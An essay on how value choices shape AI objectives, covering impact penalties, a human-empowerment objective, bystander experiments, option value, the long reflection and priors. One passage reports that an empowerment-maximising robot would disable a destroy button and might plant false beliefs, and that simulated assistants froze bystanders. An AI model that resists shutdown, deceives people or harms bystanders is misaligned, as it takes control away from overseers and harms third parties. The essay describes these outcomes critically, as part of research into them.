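The penalty also depends on how the model divides the world into states, because each state has the same weight, 1/*n*. Suppose the model contains ten states, all within easy reach at the start, and the bull is alive in four of them. Measured from the starting state, the penalty for its death is 4/10 = 0.4. If the designer adds a detail about which of two fields the living bull is in, those four states become eight out of fourteen, and the penalty rises to 0.57. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that later versions could give states unequal weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, since we often value reaching some states much more than others.

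Turner and colleagues replaced reachable states with attainable goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary goals and penalises an action *a* by

Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|.

*Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the best total score the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a*. The agent learns these values by trial and error. It scales the penalty, multiplies it by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. In tests on five small grid worlds, an agent with this penalty and a perfect model of its surroundings got the best outcome in all five. Versions that used another baseline, or penalised only losses, each failed at least one test.

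The auxiliary goals in these tests were random, and as few as five were enough. Using random goals doesn't avoid the choice of which options matter, because each goal assigned a score to every state in the model and so could depend only on distinctions the model already contained. If the travel agent's model doesn't record whether the bull is alive, no number of random goals will protect the bull. The method is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run by adjusting λ while the system runs, though someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

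### A measure of human power

The penalties so far protect the agent's own ability to reach states or goals, which may differ from what people can do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's options instead. Their robot doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. For each goal that a person might have, it estimates her *capability*, *C*, which is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The estimate relies on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Her individual power is then

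*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + … + *C*ₙ^ζ),

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

They derive this formula from a list of axioms. One of these, Neutrality, requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals she can attain to each degree, not on which goals. If she could no longer attend mass but could now attend a bullfight just as reliably, her power would stay the same. Neutrality resembles the condition that made all single options equal in Pattanaik and Xu's counting theorem, and it has similar results.

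Suppose a woman can paint her front door any of sixteen colours and can choose whether to practise her religion. Ignoring the discount for delay, the choice of colour gives her sixteen goals she can reliably attain, worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and the religious choice gives her two, worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Together they allow 32 combinations, or 5 bits. If the government banned her religion, she would still have 4 bits, but if it required every door to be white, she would have 1. By this measure, the paint rule takes four times as much power from her as the ban. Sen and Taylor made much the same complaint about counting options.

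If the designer split the religious choice into sixteen options, fifteen faiths and no faith, it would also be worth 4 bits, so the result depends on how finely the designer divides the options, as it does with counting. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the measure. One remedy they consider is to treat every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The result would then depend on how much detail the world model contains about doors and worship.

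### Protecting a person's last choice

To combine the power of different people, the robot calculates

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*),

with one term for each person. Heitzig and Potham want the total to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one, provided that the weaker one doesn't overtake the other. They also want some losses to be so serious that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power.

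If four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2, each contributes 2⁻² = ¼ to the sum, so the sum is 1 and *P* is 0. If one of them loses her only bit, her contribution rises to 1. The other three always contribute more than 0, however powerful they become, so the sum stays above 1, *P* stays below 0, and no gain to them can offset her loss. With four other people instead of three, the sum starts at 1.25, and they can offset the loss if each of them rises above 2 bits.

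In general, the person's loss outweighs any gain to *k* other people with 1 bit each if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) set ξ at 1, which guarantees this protection only against a gain to one other person. Protecting her against gains to a million people would take a ξ of about 20. Someone who thinks that large benefits to many people can justify a serious loss to one will want a low value, while someone who considers a person's last choice a right will want a high one. The formula doesn't account for what the last choice is about, so it protects a choice between two paint colours as strongly as a choice about religion.

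Further formulas combine these totals over time and across uncertain futures. Heitzig and Potham call six of the resulting parameters "normative".

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| γₕ | Goals that take a person longer to attain count for more |
| γᵣ | People's power in the distant future counts for more |
| ζ | Reliable options count for more, relative to uncertain ones |
| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection |
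| η | The robot prefers steadier human power over time |
| ρ | The robot tries harder to reduce uncertainty about human power |

A seventh number controls how hard the robot tries to increase the final total. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise this total completely, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

### How such a robot would behave

They predict that the robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, especially if the action was irreversible. In their example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of attaining her goal by 1%. Her capability is about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it first asks her to confirm, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot will most likely ask once. The travel agent might also ask once before buying a non-refundable bullfight ticket,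 but only to check that the customer hadn't made a mistake in her request.

The robot would also limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes with long menus. The best number of options is (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that serves her goal. If β is 3, the robot would offer about 19 excursions when ζ is 2 and about 10 when ζ is 3. An agent that maximised the customer's empowerment would offer as many as it could.

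A robot with this objective would usually let people pause it but usually prevent them from destroying it. A working pause button gives a person one more choice, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused. In a simulation where she has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot keeps the pause button working as long as the chance that she will use it is below about one in eleven. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it, because she would then lose its help permanently. This is worrying, since people would want these buttons most when they no longer trusted the robot, and a robot that overrated its own usefulness would disable them too readily. Anyone who thinks people should be able to shut down a machine whether or not it helps them will reject this part of the objective.

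Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. They aren't sure that this is undesirable, because it would happen only when it increased people's power overall. Most of this evidence comes from toy models and informal argument. In their 2025 experiment, a robot with an earlier version of the objective shared a grid world with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go.

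### Who counts

Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in their approach. They suggest checking the choice of possible goals and the level of detail in the world model, since an error in either might make the robot overestimate how much power people have. They also expect that in large settings it will be difficult to determine who counts as human.

Bulls plainly don't, so the robot would protect a bull only where that affected people's goals. But suppose the designer included the bull as an individual, with 1 bit while alive and 0 bits once dead, and set ξ at 2. Its death would raise its contribution to the sum from 0.25 to 1. If 10,000 spectators had 10 bits each, their contributions would add up to less than 0.01, so even unlimited power for all of them couldn't offset that increase. Including the bull therefore makes the bullfight almost impossible to justify,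 and none of the six parameters settles whether the designer should include it.

Leaving out a person can also do harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated worlds in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues goals nearby. Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes that can block both people. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. In every layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, looking three steps ahead, and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither was trained to help or harm the bystander. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if his actions had less influence over his future position than they would have had with an assistant that moved at random.

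| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when maximising the user's empowerment | Disempowers the bystander when helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes ended up standing on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Some that could freeze him did so whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated his movements as noise. The empowerment measure already assumed that he would move at random, so the assistant using that measure gained less by stopping him.

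These rates don't show how often real assistants harm bystanders, since the program that generated the layouts was designed to hem the user in with boxes. They also depend on the baseline. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left him there because freeing him didn't help the user. The researchers counted leaving him there as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free him by accident. Compared with having no assistant, he lost nothing. But the gap between 27% and 96% came from the assistants' objectives, since their abilities were the same and no choice of baseline explains it.

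Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased his empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse. The researchers weighted both people equally and acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to put first. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, whichever person had less power would get more weight, which is a definite but disputed answer to that question.

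### Whether visible parameters are enough

Heitzig and Potham note that changing the parameters can adjust some of the trade-offs, and they want the AI ethics and safety community to debate whether systems should have objectives of this kind. A supporter could add that every system makes such trade-offs, and that it is better to make them with numbers people can see and change. Brazilek and colleagues had to watch what current AI travel agents booked to find out how they treat animals. By contrast, anyone who knows ξ can calculate in a few lines when the robot would sacrifice one person's last choice for the sake of others, and can object before anyone builds the robot.

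This is an advantage, but only for what the parameters control. When every option is certain, each *C* is 1 and ζ makes no difference, so no setting of the six numbers would make the religious choice in the example worth more than the sixteen colours. The axioms also rule out a γᵣ of exactly 1, so future power always counts for a little less than present power, which many philosophers think is wrong. A designer who disagrees with either result has to reject an axiom.

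Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by how likely the person is to have each one. But, as Taylor's comparison of traffic lights with worship illustrates, how often something comes up is a poor guide to how much it matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an objective based on attaining goals can give a system reasons to manipulate which goals count, a problem they address in a companion paper.

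Much of the rest would be hard to see. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about the world and about human aims. That list would probably reflect what people write about, as the travel agents' treatment of captive dolphins seems to. A critic who thinks ξ is too low can propose a higher number, but would have to search the model to find out whether it contains too many kinds of paint and too few kinds of worship.

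## Reversibility and the value of waiting

Since no measure of people's options suits everyone, the designer might use a simpler rule: when in doubt, the agent should choose actions that people can undo. It would hold a hotel room for a day before paying for it, and check with the customer before buying anything non-refundable. Most people would call this prudent, whatever their philosophical views. But to follow the rule in harder cases, the agent has to know which actions people can undo and how much to give up to keep a choice open.

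### What it takes to undo something

Nobody can undo an act in every physical detail. A customer who gets a refund has still spent ten minutes on the phone, and her bank statement has two extra lines. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time is linear. When people call an act reversible, they mean that someone could restore what mattered about the earlier state without too great a sacrifice. They may disagree about what mattered and how much sacrifice is acceptable.

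If a company fells a forest and replants it, the forest may contain as much timber in sixty years as it did before, so the company can say it has reversed the felling. An ecologist who cares about beetles that live only in very old oaks will disagree, because the beetles will have died out long before the new oaks are old enough. Someone who valued the forest because nobody had planted it can't get that back, since somebody planted the new one. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds that outsiders may never know whether a repair was good enough. That seems likely here, because only people who loved the old forest can say whether the new one replaces it.

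When a bull dies in the ring, its breeder can raise another and restore the herd to its former size. Death still seems the clearest case of a permanent loss, and whether the new bull makes up for it depends on whether individuals matter or only the total. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, has the same dispute about humans. On the *total view*, or totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. A *critical-level* view counts only how far each life rises above or falls below some threshold. On a *person-affecting* view, in its simplest form, a loss must be a loss to somebody who exists.

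Suppose a woman who would have had 40 more units of welfare dies, and a couple then has an extra child whose life contains 40 units. Another couple decides against having a child whose life would have contained 4 units. The critical level is 10.

| View | How much of the woman's 40 units the extra child makes up for | What the world loses because the other child is never born |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40 | 4 |
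| Critical-level | 30 | Nothing (it gains 6) |
| Person-affecting | 0 | Nothing |

For a totalist, later births can make up for both a death and a missed birth, so the main permanent loss is extinction, because it leaves nobody to have children. On the person-affecting view, every death is permanent, but extinction takes nothing from the people who would have been born later. A critical-level theorist must also worry about creating people whose lives fall below the critical level, because nobody can undo a life already lived. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on how humanity should decide its long-term future, notes that the best world according to totalism might be actively bad on a critical-level view. Supporters of these views could all promise to avoid irreversible harm and still disagree about whether to fill a planet with barely happy people.

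### What waiting is worth

An act that people agree is irreversible may still be worth doing, and economists have a way to calculate when to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. They found that the chance to learn more adds to the value of leaving the land alone, even for someone who isn't risk-averse. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if people are uncertain, can't undo the act, and can learn something by waiting.

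Suppose that developing a piece of land now yields 10. If the owner waits, she will find out whether the forest on it is worth 20 or nothing. If it is worth nothing, she can still develop the land, but developing it later yields only 8. With a 0.4 chance that the forest is valuable, waiting is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 8 = 12.8, so she should wait. With a 0.1 chance, waiting is worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, so she should develop now.

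| Chance that the forest is valuable | Develop now | Wait but learn nothing | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 12.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |

The quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. Waiting without learning is 2 worse than developing now, so the owner should wait only if learning is worth more than 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized in the study of investment. The option value is the net value of preservation when the owner expects to learn. At a chance of 0.4, the option value is 12.8 − 10 = 2.8, so she should build now if any further cost of delay is more than 2.8. According to Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, some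 results change if the owner can develop any share of the land instead of all or none.

Under this method, waiting is better whenever the chance is above one in six, but this threshold depends on how much a valuable forest is worth. If it is worth 12 instead of 20, the chance must be above one half, and if it is worth 100, a chance above about 2% is enough. People who disagree about the value of wild forests can therefore agree on every step of the calculation and still reach opposite conclusions. Similarly, the ranking of passes in Kreps's model depended on the forecast of a customer's tastes.

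The example also assumes that waiting will settle the question. A year of fieldwork can show whether a rare orchid grows in the forest, but not whether a forest has value apart from anyone's use or enjoyment of it. If *c* is the probability that waiting brings an answer, then with a 0.4 chance that the forest is valuable, waiting is worth 8 + 4.8*c*. This is more than 10 only if *c* is above about 0.42, so someone who thinks philosophers are unlikely to settle the question by the deadline should build now.

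### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity should wait before making its largest choices. Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes at length from Ord's plan in *The Precipice* before attacking it. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction and keep it low. It would then hold a *long reflection* on what it wants, and put off any step that might lock in a large part of its future, such as altering human biology. It would set out to achieve its potential only after that. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

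In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill bases his case for a long reflection on how often careful people have been badly wrong. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet he defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* applies this to space travel. People who had settled the stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and people who did so today might take factory farming. MacAskill argues that if humanity may last for billions of years, spending 10,000 years on reflection is like spending a few minutes on choosing a career, which anyone would do.

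MacAskill wants people to commit to as little as possible in the meantime, even about method. They would pursue only what seems good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgments. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, he thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

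This is a strong argument if the stakes are as large as he believes, because a very valuable forest made waiting worthwhile in the land example even at a small probability. The wait may also be shorter than early estimates. MacAskill's more recent essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He adds that with superintelligent help the reflection might not take long in calendar time. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of it could achieve more than people could in a thousand.

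### What delay costs

MacAskill says that even a million years is very little time, since Earth may stay habitable for up to a billion. A totalist who counts welfare equally whenever it occurs might agree, because the loss is about 0.1%. But someone who discounts future welfare by 1% a year would think that starting a century late reduces the value of the future to about 37% of what it would have been, and that starting 10,000 years late leaves almost nothing. Someone with a person-affecting view would see little loss in delaying space settlement, because the settlers don't exist yet, but delaying changes to human biology could deprive living people of many years of life. A critical-level theorist may welcome any delay to a plan for vast numbers of barely happy minds.

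Delay also leaves more time for disaster, as a reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected. If the risk of extinction were one in a million each year, the total risk would be about 1% over 10,000 years of reflection and about 63% over a million years. MacAskill assumes that people will have reduced the risk to "basically zero", but for a million years of reflection, the annual risk would have to be far below one in a million.

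Somebody also has to decide what happens to animals in the meantime. MacAskill suggests that humanity might fix some particularly bad present problems, such as poverty, along the way. People who consider factory farming an atrocity will want it on that list, while others will treat it as a question to reflect on and leave the farms open. If the farms stay open and people eventually conclude that this was wrong, they won't be able to compensate the animals that died.

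Hanson doubts that anyone could keep the world static. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost, so preventing such changes for centuries would take what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had similarly asked why people would ever want to stop if they really could do philosophy together for 10,000 years.

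In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of Hanson's article, one defender replied that even an endless reflection might be better than AI destroying humanity or economic pressure changing human values beyond recognition. That comparison is fair if those are the alternatives, but another participant pointed out that people will probably settle what happens with AI within a century or two, well before a reflection of several centuries could finish. The forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* adds that measures to reduce existential risk can themselves close off moral options. For example, if making the world safe requires a powerful global authority, humanity will have made one of its largest choices before it starts to reflect.

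A pause might make people worse at thinking too. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world fail at trade, engineering and even war, so these activities encourage habits that are useful in moral philosophy. In a society without growth, people might use moral arguments to compete for a fixed stock of resources. The essay criticizes a harsh version of the proposal that excludes growth, which MacAskill hasn't clearly endorsed, and its evidence is mostly anecdotal. Still, it identifies a real difficulty, because the conditions of the reflection will influence its result. MacAskill wants deliberation in which better arguments win over time, but as Wei Dai commented under the 2026 essay, people strongly disagree about which arguments are better.

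### Who will use the option

The owner of the forest could trust herself to act on what she learned, but humanity has to rely on whoever is in charge later. Some people argue that the value of waiting favours preventing extinction even for someone who suspects that the future will contain more suffering than happiness, because a surviving humanity can still choose extinction later, while extinction can't be reversed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to have both the power and the will to stop, since a world where they had both would probably not be so bad.

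Suppose careful altruists and callous rulers are equally likely to control the future. Under the altruists there is a 10% chance of a harm of 10, and under the callous rulers there is a 50% chance of a harm of 100. The altruists' futures contribute 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 to the expected harm, and the callous rulers' futures contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. If only the altruists would use the option to stop, it could remove at most 0.5 of the 25.5, or about 2%. Brauner and Grosse-Holz support reducing extinction risk, but in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* they also conclude, without these invented numbers, that option value adds little to the case for it.

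How much this matters depends on one's ethics. Lukas Gloor, whom the essay quotes, raises the objection on behalf of views that prioritize preventing very bad outcomes. He grants that option value becomes highly relevant for people who find it reasonably likely that very good futures matter just as much. Those people may still worry about who will make the later choices. One reason is that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, think humanity is very unlikely to reach a near-best future unless people try hard to reach one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, also points out that any effort to secure a long and happy future raises the chance of a long and miserable one.

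None of this counts against keeping options open in general, though one reader complained that the essay's title might suggest it does. Keeping options open may even be a reason to delay space settlement. Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer quoted in the essay, warns that if people spread out before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to coordinate on preventing suffering. Waiting would then preserve their ability to coordinate.

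### Caution and the present state of affairs

A preference for reversible acts is easiest to defend when waiting sacrifices little on every serious view and leaves everyone as able to act later as they are now. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. No such travel is imminent, so a totalist gives up very little by accepting this today, and people who fear that settlers would spread suffering gain time. The paper also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Countries founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

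Bullfighting is a harder case. A parliament that bans it can lift the ban later, but by then breeders may have given up the fighting bull and the knowledge of how to train matadors may be lost. If parliament waits, it can still pass the ban next year, but more bulls will have died in the meantime. Each choice is legally reversible but destroys something that one side cares about, so a preference for reversible acts can't settle the matter without a judgment about which loss counts. Sunstein describes a precautionary principle that has people pay a premium to "freeze the status quo" while they learn more, which here would mean letting the fights continue.

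Imagining a different history can test whether such caution is more than a preference for the present. Suppose Spain had banned bullfighting a century ago and someone now proposed to bring it back. If the cautious advice would then be to keep the ban, even though the arguments about the bulls and the spectators are the same, the advice depends mainly on which arrangement came first. That can be reasonable, since people plan around existing arrangements and breeders have invested in their herds, but the designer can estimate the losses from change and weigh them against the harm to the bulls. If she lets the agent keep booking bullfights until philosophers settle the question, she should ask whether she would have introduced bullfighting on the same evidence.

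## Priors, simplicity and the choice of reference machine

An agent that waits for evidence about bulls still has to decide what the evidence supports. That depends partly on its *prior*, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees data. A learning system needs a prior even if its designer tries to give it no view about animals and lets it learn one from veterinary studies and brain scans. Two systems with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same studies.

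David Hume saw the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. We expect patterns to continue because they have continued before, but that is a reason only for someone who already trusts past patterns. Nelson Goodman added that even someone who trusts them has to decide which ones. Call a thing *grue* if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue.

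Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" (green if examined before 2030 and blue otherwise) and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise). They would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise", so "green" would seem to them like the odd word that mentions a date.

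The travel agent could face a less contrived version. Suppose it has read hundreds of studies that found signs of pain in injured cattle, horses and dogs, but no studies of a bull during a fight. "Injured mammals feel pain" and "injured mammals feel pain, except in a bullring" fit all the studies equally well. The second hypothesis is close to a view that some people hold, since some defenders of bullfighting argue that the fight dulls the bull's pain.

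### The no-free-lunch theorem

Computer scientists have proved theorems about this problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, you predict whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for making the predictions. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time, even one that always predicts the opposite of what has been observed.

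David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general theorem in the 1990s. It concerns learning to sort cases into two classes. An algorithm sees labels for *n* of *m* possible cases, where *n* is less than *m*. Its expected error rate on the unseen cases, averaged uniformly over all possible relationships between cases and labels, is one half for every algorithm. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

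Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends on the uniform average. If all histories are equally likely, then after a hundred tasty breakfasts the chance of another is still one half. Using this average therefore means assuming that nobody can learn anything, which is why all methods do equally badly. Wolpert had argued that any other weighting of the possible worlds could favour one algorithm as easily as another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has to justify assigning probabilities to possible worlds at all, and uniform ones in particular.

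Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real datasets are highly compressible, unlike a uniform sample. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in a thousand has a description 11 or more bits shorter than itself, so a uniform sample consists almost entirely of patternless data. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images and gave them to networks built for computer vision. The networks were still biased toward the correct labels over random ones. This is good evidence that one kind of prior suits many practical problems, but it doesn't answer Hume, because it relies on past datasets to predict what future ones will be like.

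These objections don't refute a weaker claim, that for any algorithm that takes only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is no reason for despair, since many standard methods also take a *model*, a set of hypotheses that the user supplies. One can then prove that a method does as well as possible relative to that model. The travel agent's designer could therefore defend her learning method on neutral grounds, but she would need another defence for the hypotheses about bulls that she gave it.

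### Weighing programs by their length

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that includes every hypothesis a computer could express. It treats each program as a hypothesis about a sequence of observations. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. To predict the next observation, the method discards the programs that got an earlier one wrong and compares the total weight of the remaining programs for each possible prediction. Programs can also represent random processes, in which case the method lowers the weight of those that made the actual observations improbable.

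This looks like Occam's razor in mathematical form, and it comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose a predictor loses 1 bit when it gives probability one half to what happens, 2 bits when it gives one quarter, and so on. Over a sequence of any length, Solomonoff's method loses at most 20 bits more in total than a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻²⁰.

But *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds because every hypothesis has some weight, so it doesn't depend on simplicity. If the designer gave a long program a weight of one half and shared the rest among the others, she would get a guarantee of the same form, with different numbers. The paper also describes a theorem on which choosing the weights amounts to choosing the *reference machine*, the computer or language used to measure a program's length. So a designer who says she just prefers simple hypotheses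 still has to say which machine she is using to measure simplicity.

### Two machines with different head starts

The usual reply is that the choice hardly matters. Let *K*ᵤ(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine U, and *K*ᵥ(*x*) the length on machine V. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant *c*, which depends on the two machines but not on *x*, such that

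|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

Each machine can run the other's programs with an interpreter placed in front of them, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter. If *x* is a billion bits long and *c* is a thousand bits, the difference is negligible.

The theorem fixes the machines first and then considers every *x*. If we fix *x* first, we can choose a machine that makes the difference as large as we like. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example. Suppose we toss a coin a million times and record the results. On an ordinary machine, the record almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, so its probability is about 2 to the power of minus one million. We can then build a second machine that prints the record when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This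 machine can still run every program, but it gives the record a probability of more than one half.

Much smaller differences could change a booking. Let hypothesis A be that a bull in the ring feels nothing, and B that it feels pain. On machine U, A takes 10 bits and B takes 20, so A starts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 ahead. On machine V, the lengths are swapped. Suppose each new study's result is twice as probable if B is true, so each study doubles the odds in favour of B.

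| Studies | Odds on machine U | Odds on machine V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for B |
| 10 | Even | 1,048,576 to 1 for B |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 for B | About a billion to 1 for B |

After 20 studies both agents are almost certain of B, and the choice of machine no longer matters. Before then, their bookings can differ. In the original bullfight example, the bull stands to lose three times what the customer gains, so an agent that counts equal suffering equally should book the flamenco show once B is more than one third likely. The agent with machine V does so from the start, while the agent with machine U begins by booking bullfights. The ninth study raises B's probability to exactly one third for that agent, and it switches to flamenco after the tenth.

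Now suppose that A and B predict the same observations. A might be the view that the bull's brain responds to injury as ours does but without any feeling, and B the view that the feeling is there too. Every study result is then equally probable under both, so the odds will always remain 1,024 to 1 for A on U and 1,024 to 1 for B on V. The agents will never agree about this bull, even though both give every hypothesis a nonzero probability and update correctly on every study.

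### When evidence brings opinions together

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who start with different priors will often come to agree. Their condition, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, is that every event with a positive probability under your prior also has a positive probability under mine. You should then be certain that my predictions about the whole future will get closer and closer to yours. If the condition also holds in the other direction, we should both be certain of this. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary too.

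Suppose Ben is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, while Carla thinks it equally likely that the rate is 50% or 60%. Ben can be certain that Carla will agree with him after enough flips, but she can't be certain that they will ever agree, because she thinks the coin may be fair and Ben has ruled that out. If a designer gives zero probability to the hypothesis that bulls feel pain, her agent will be like Ben, and no number of studies will change its view.

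Defenders of Bayesian methods use such results to answer the charge that priors are subjective, and the answer works fairly well for Solomonoff's method. If a program can simulate the process that generates the data, predictions based on U and on V will both approach the true probabilities, with probability 1. But *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) stresses that merging results guarantee agreement only for priors that start "sufficiently close", in a precise sense related to the condition above. The classical theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it applies only to predictions about observations, so two agents can agree about everything a bull will ever do and still disagree about whether it feels anything.

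A prior over computable worlds also excludes some views. It allows for chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities, but gives no probability to a world that follows a law no program could compute. Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding depends on uncomputable physical processes, and some religious believers would say that God's choices are uncomputable too. Sterkenburg notes that calling the prior universal commits one to the stance that we will only ever meet sequences that a computable process produced, which is hard to evaluate. The exclusion probably makes little difference to a travel agent, because some program fits any finite set of observations, but the agent could never come to believe the excluded law itself.

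A defender might say that the limit lies in our methods, not in nature, because any predictor people could build is a program, and Solomonoff's method does nearly as well as every program. But nobody can build Solomonoff's method itself, because no program can compute its predictions exactly. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows that no computable substitute is fully general. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns no higher probability than the alternative. A program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg adds that two computable approximations to Solomonoff's method need not converge on the same predictions. People who approximate the method because it can't be computed therefore can't rely on convergence to answer the worry about the choice of machine.

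### An agent that never explores

The travel agent also acts, and its actions determine what it observes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that a bad choice of reference machine can stop such an agent from ever trying anything new.

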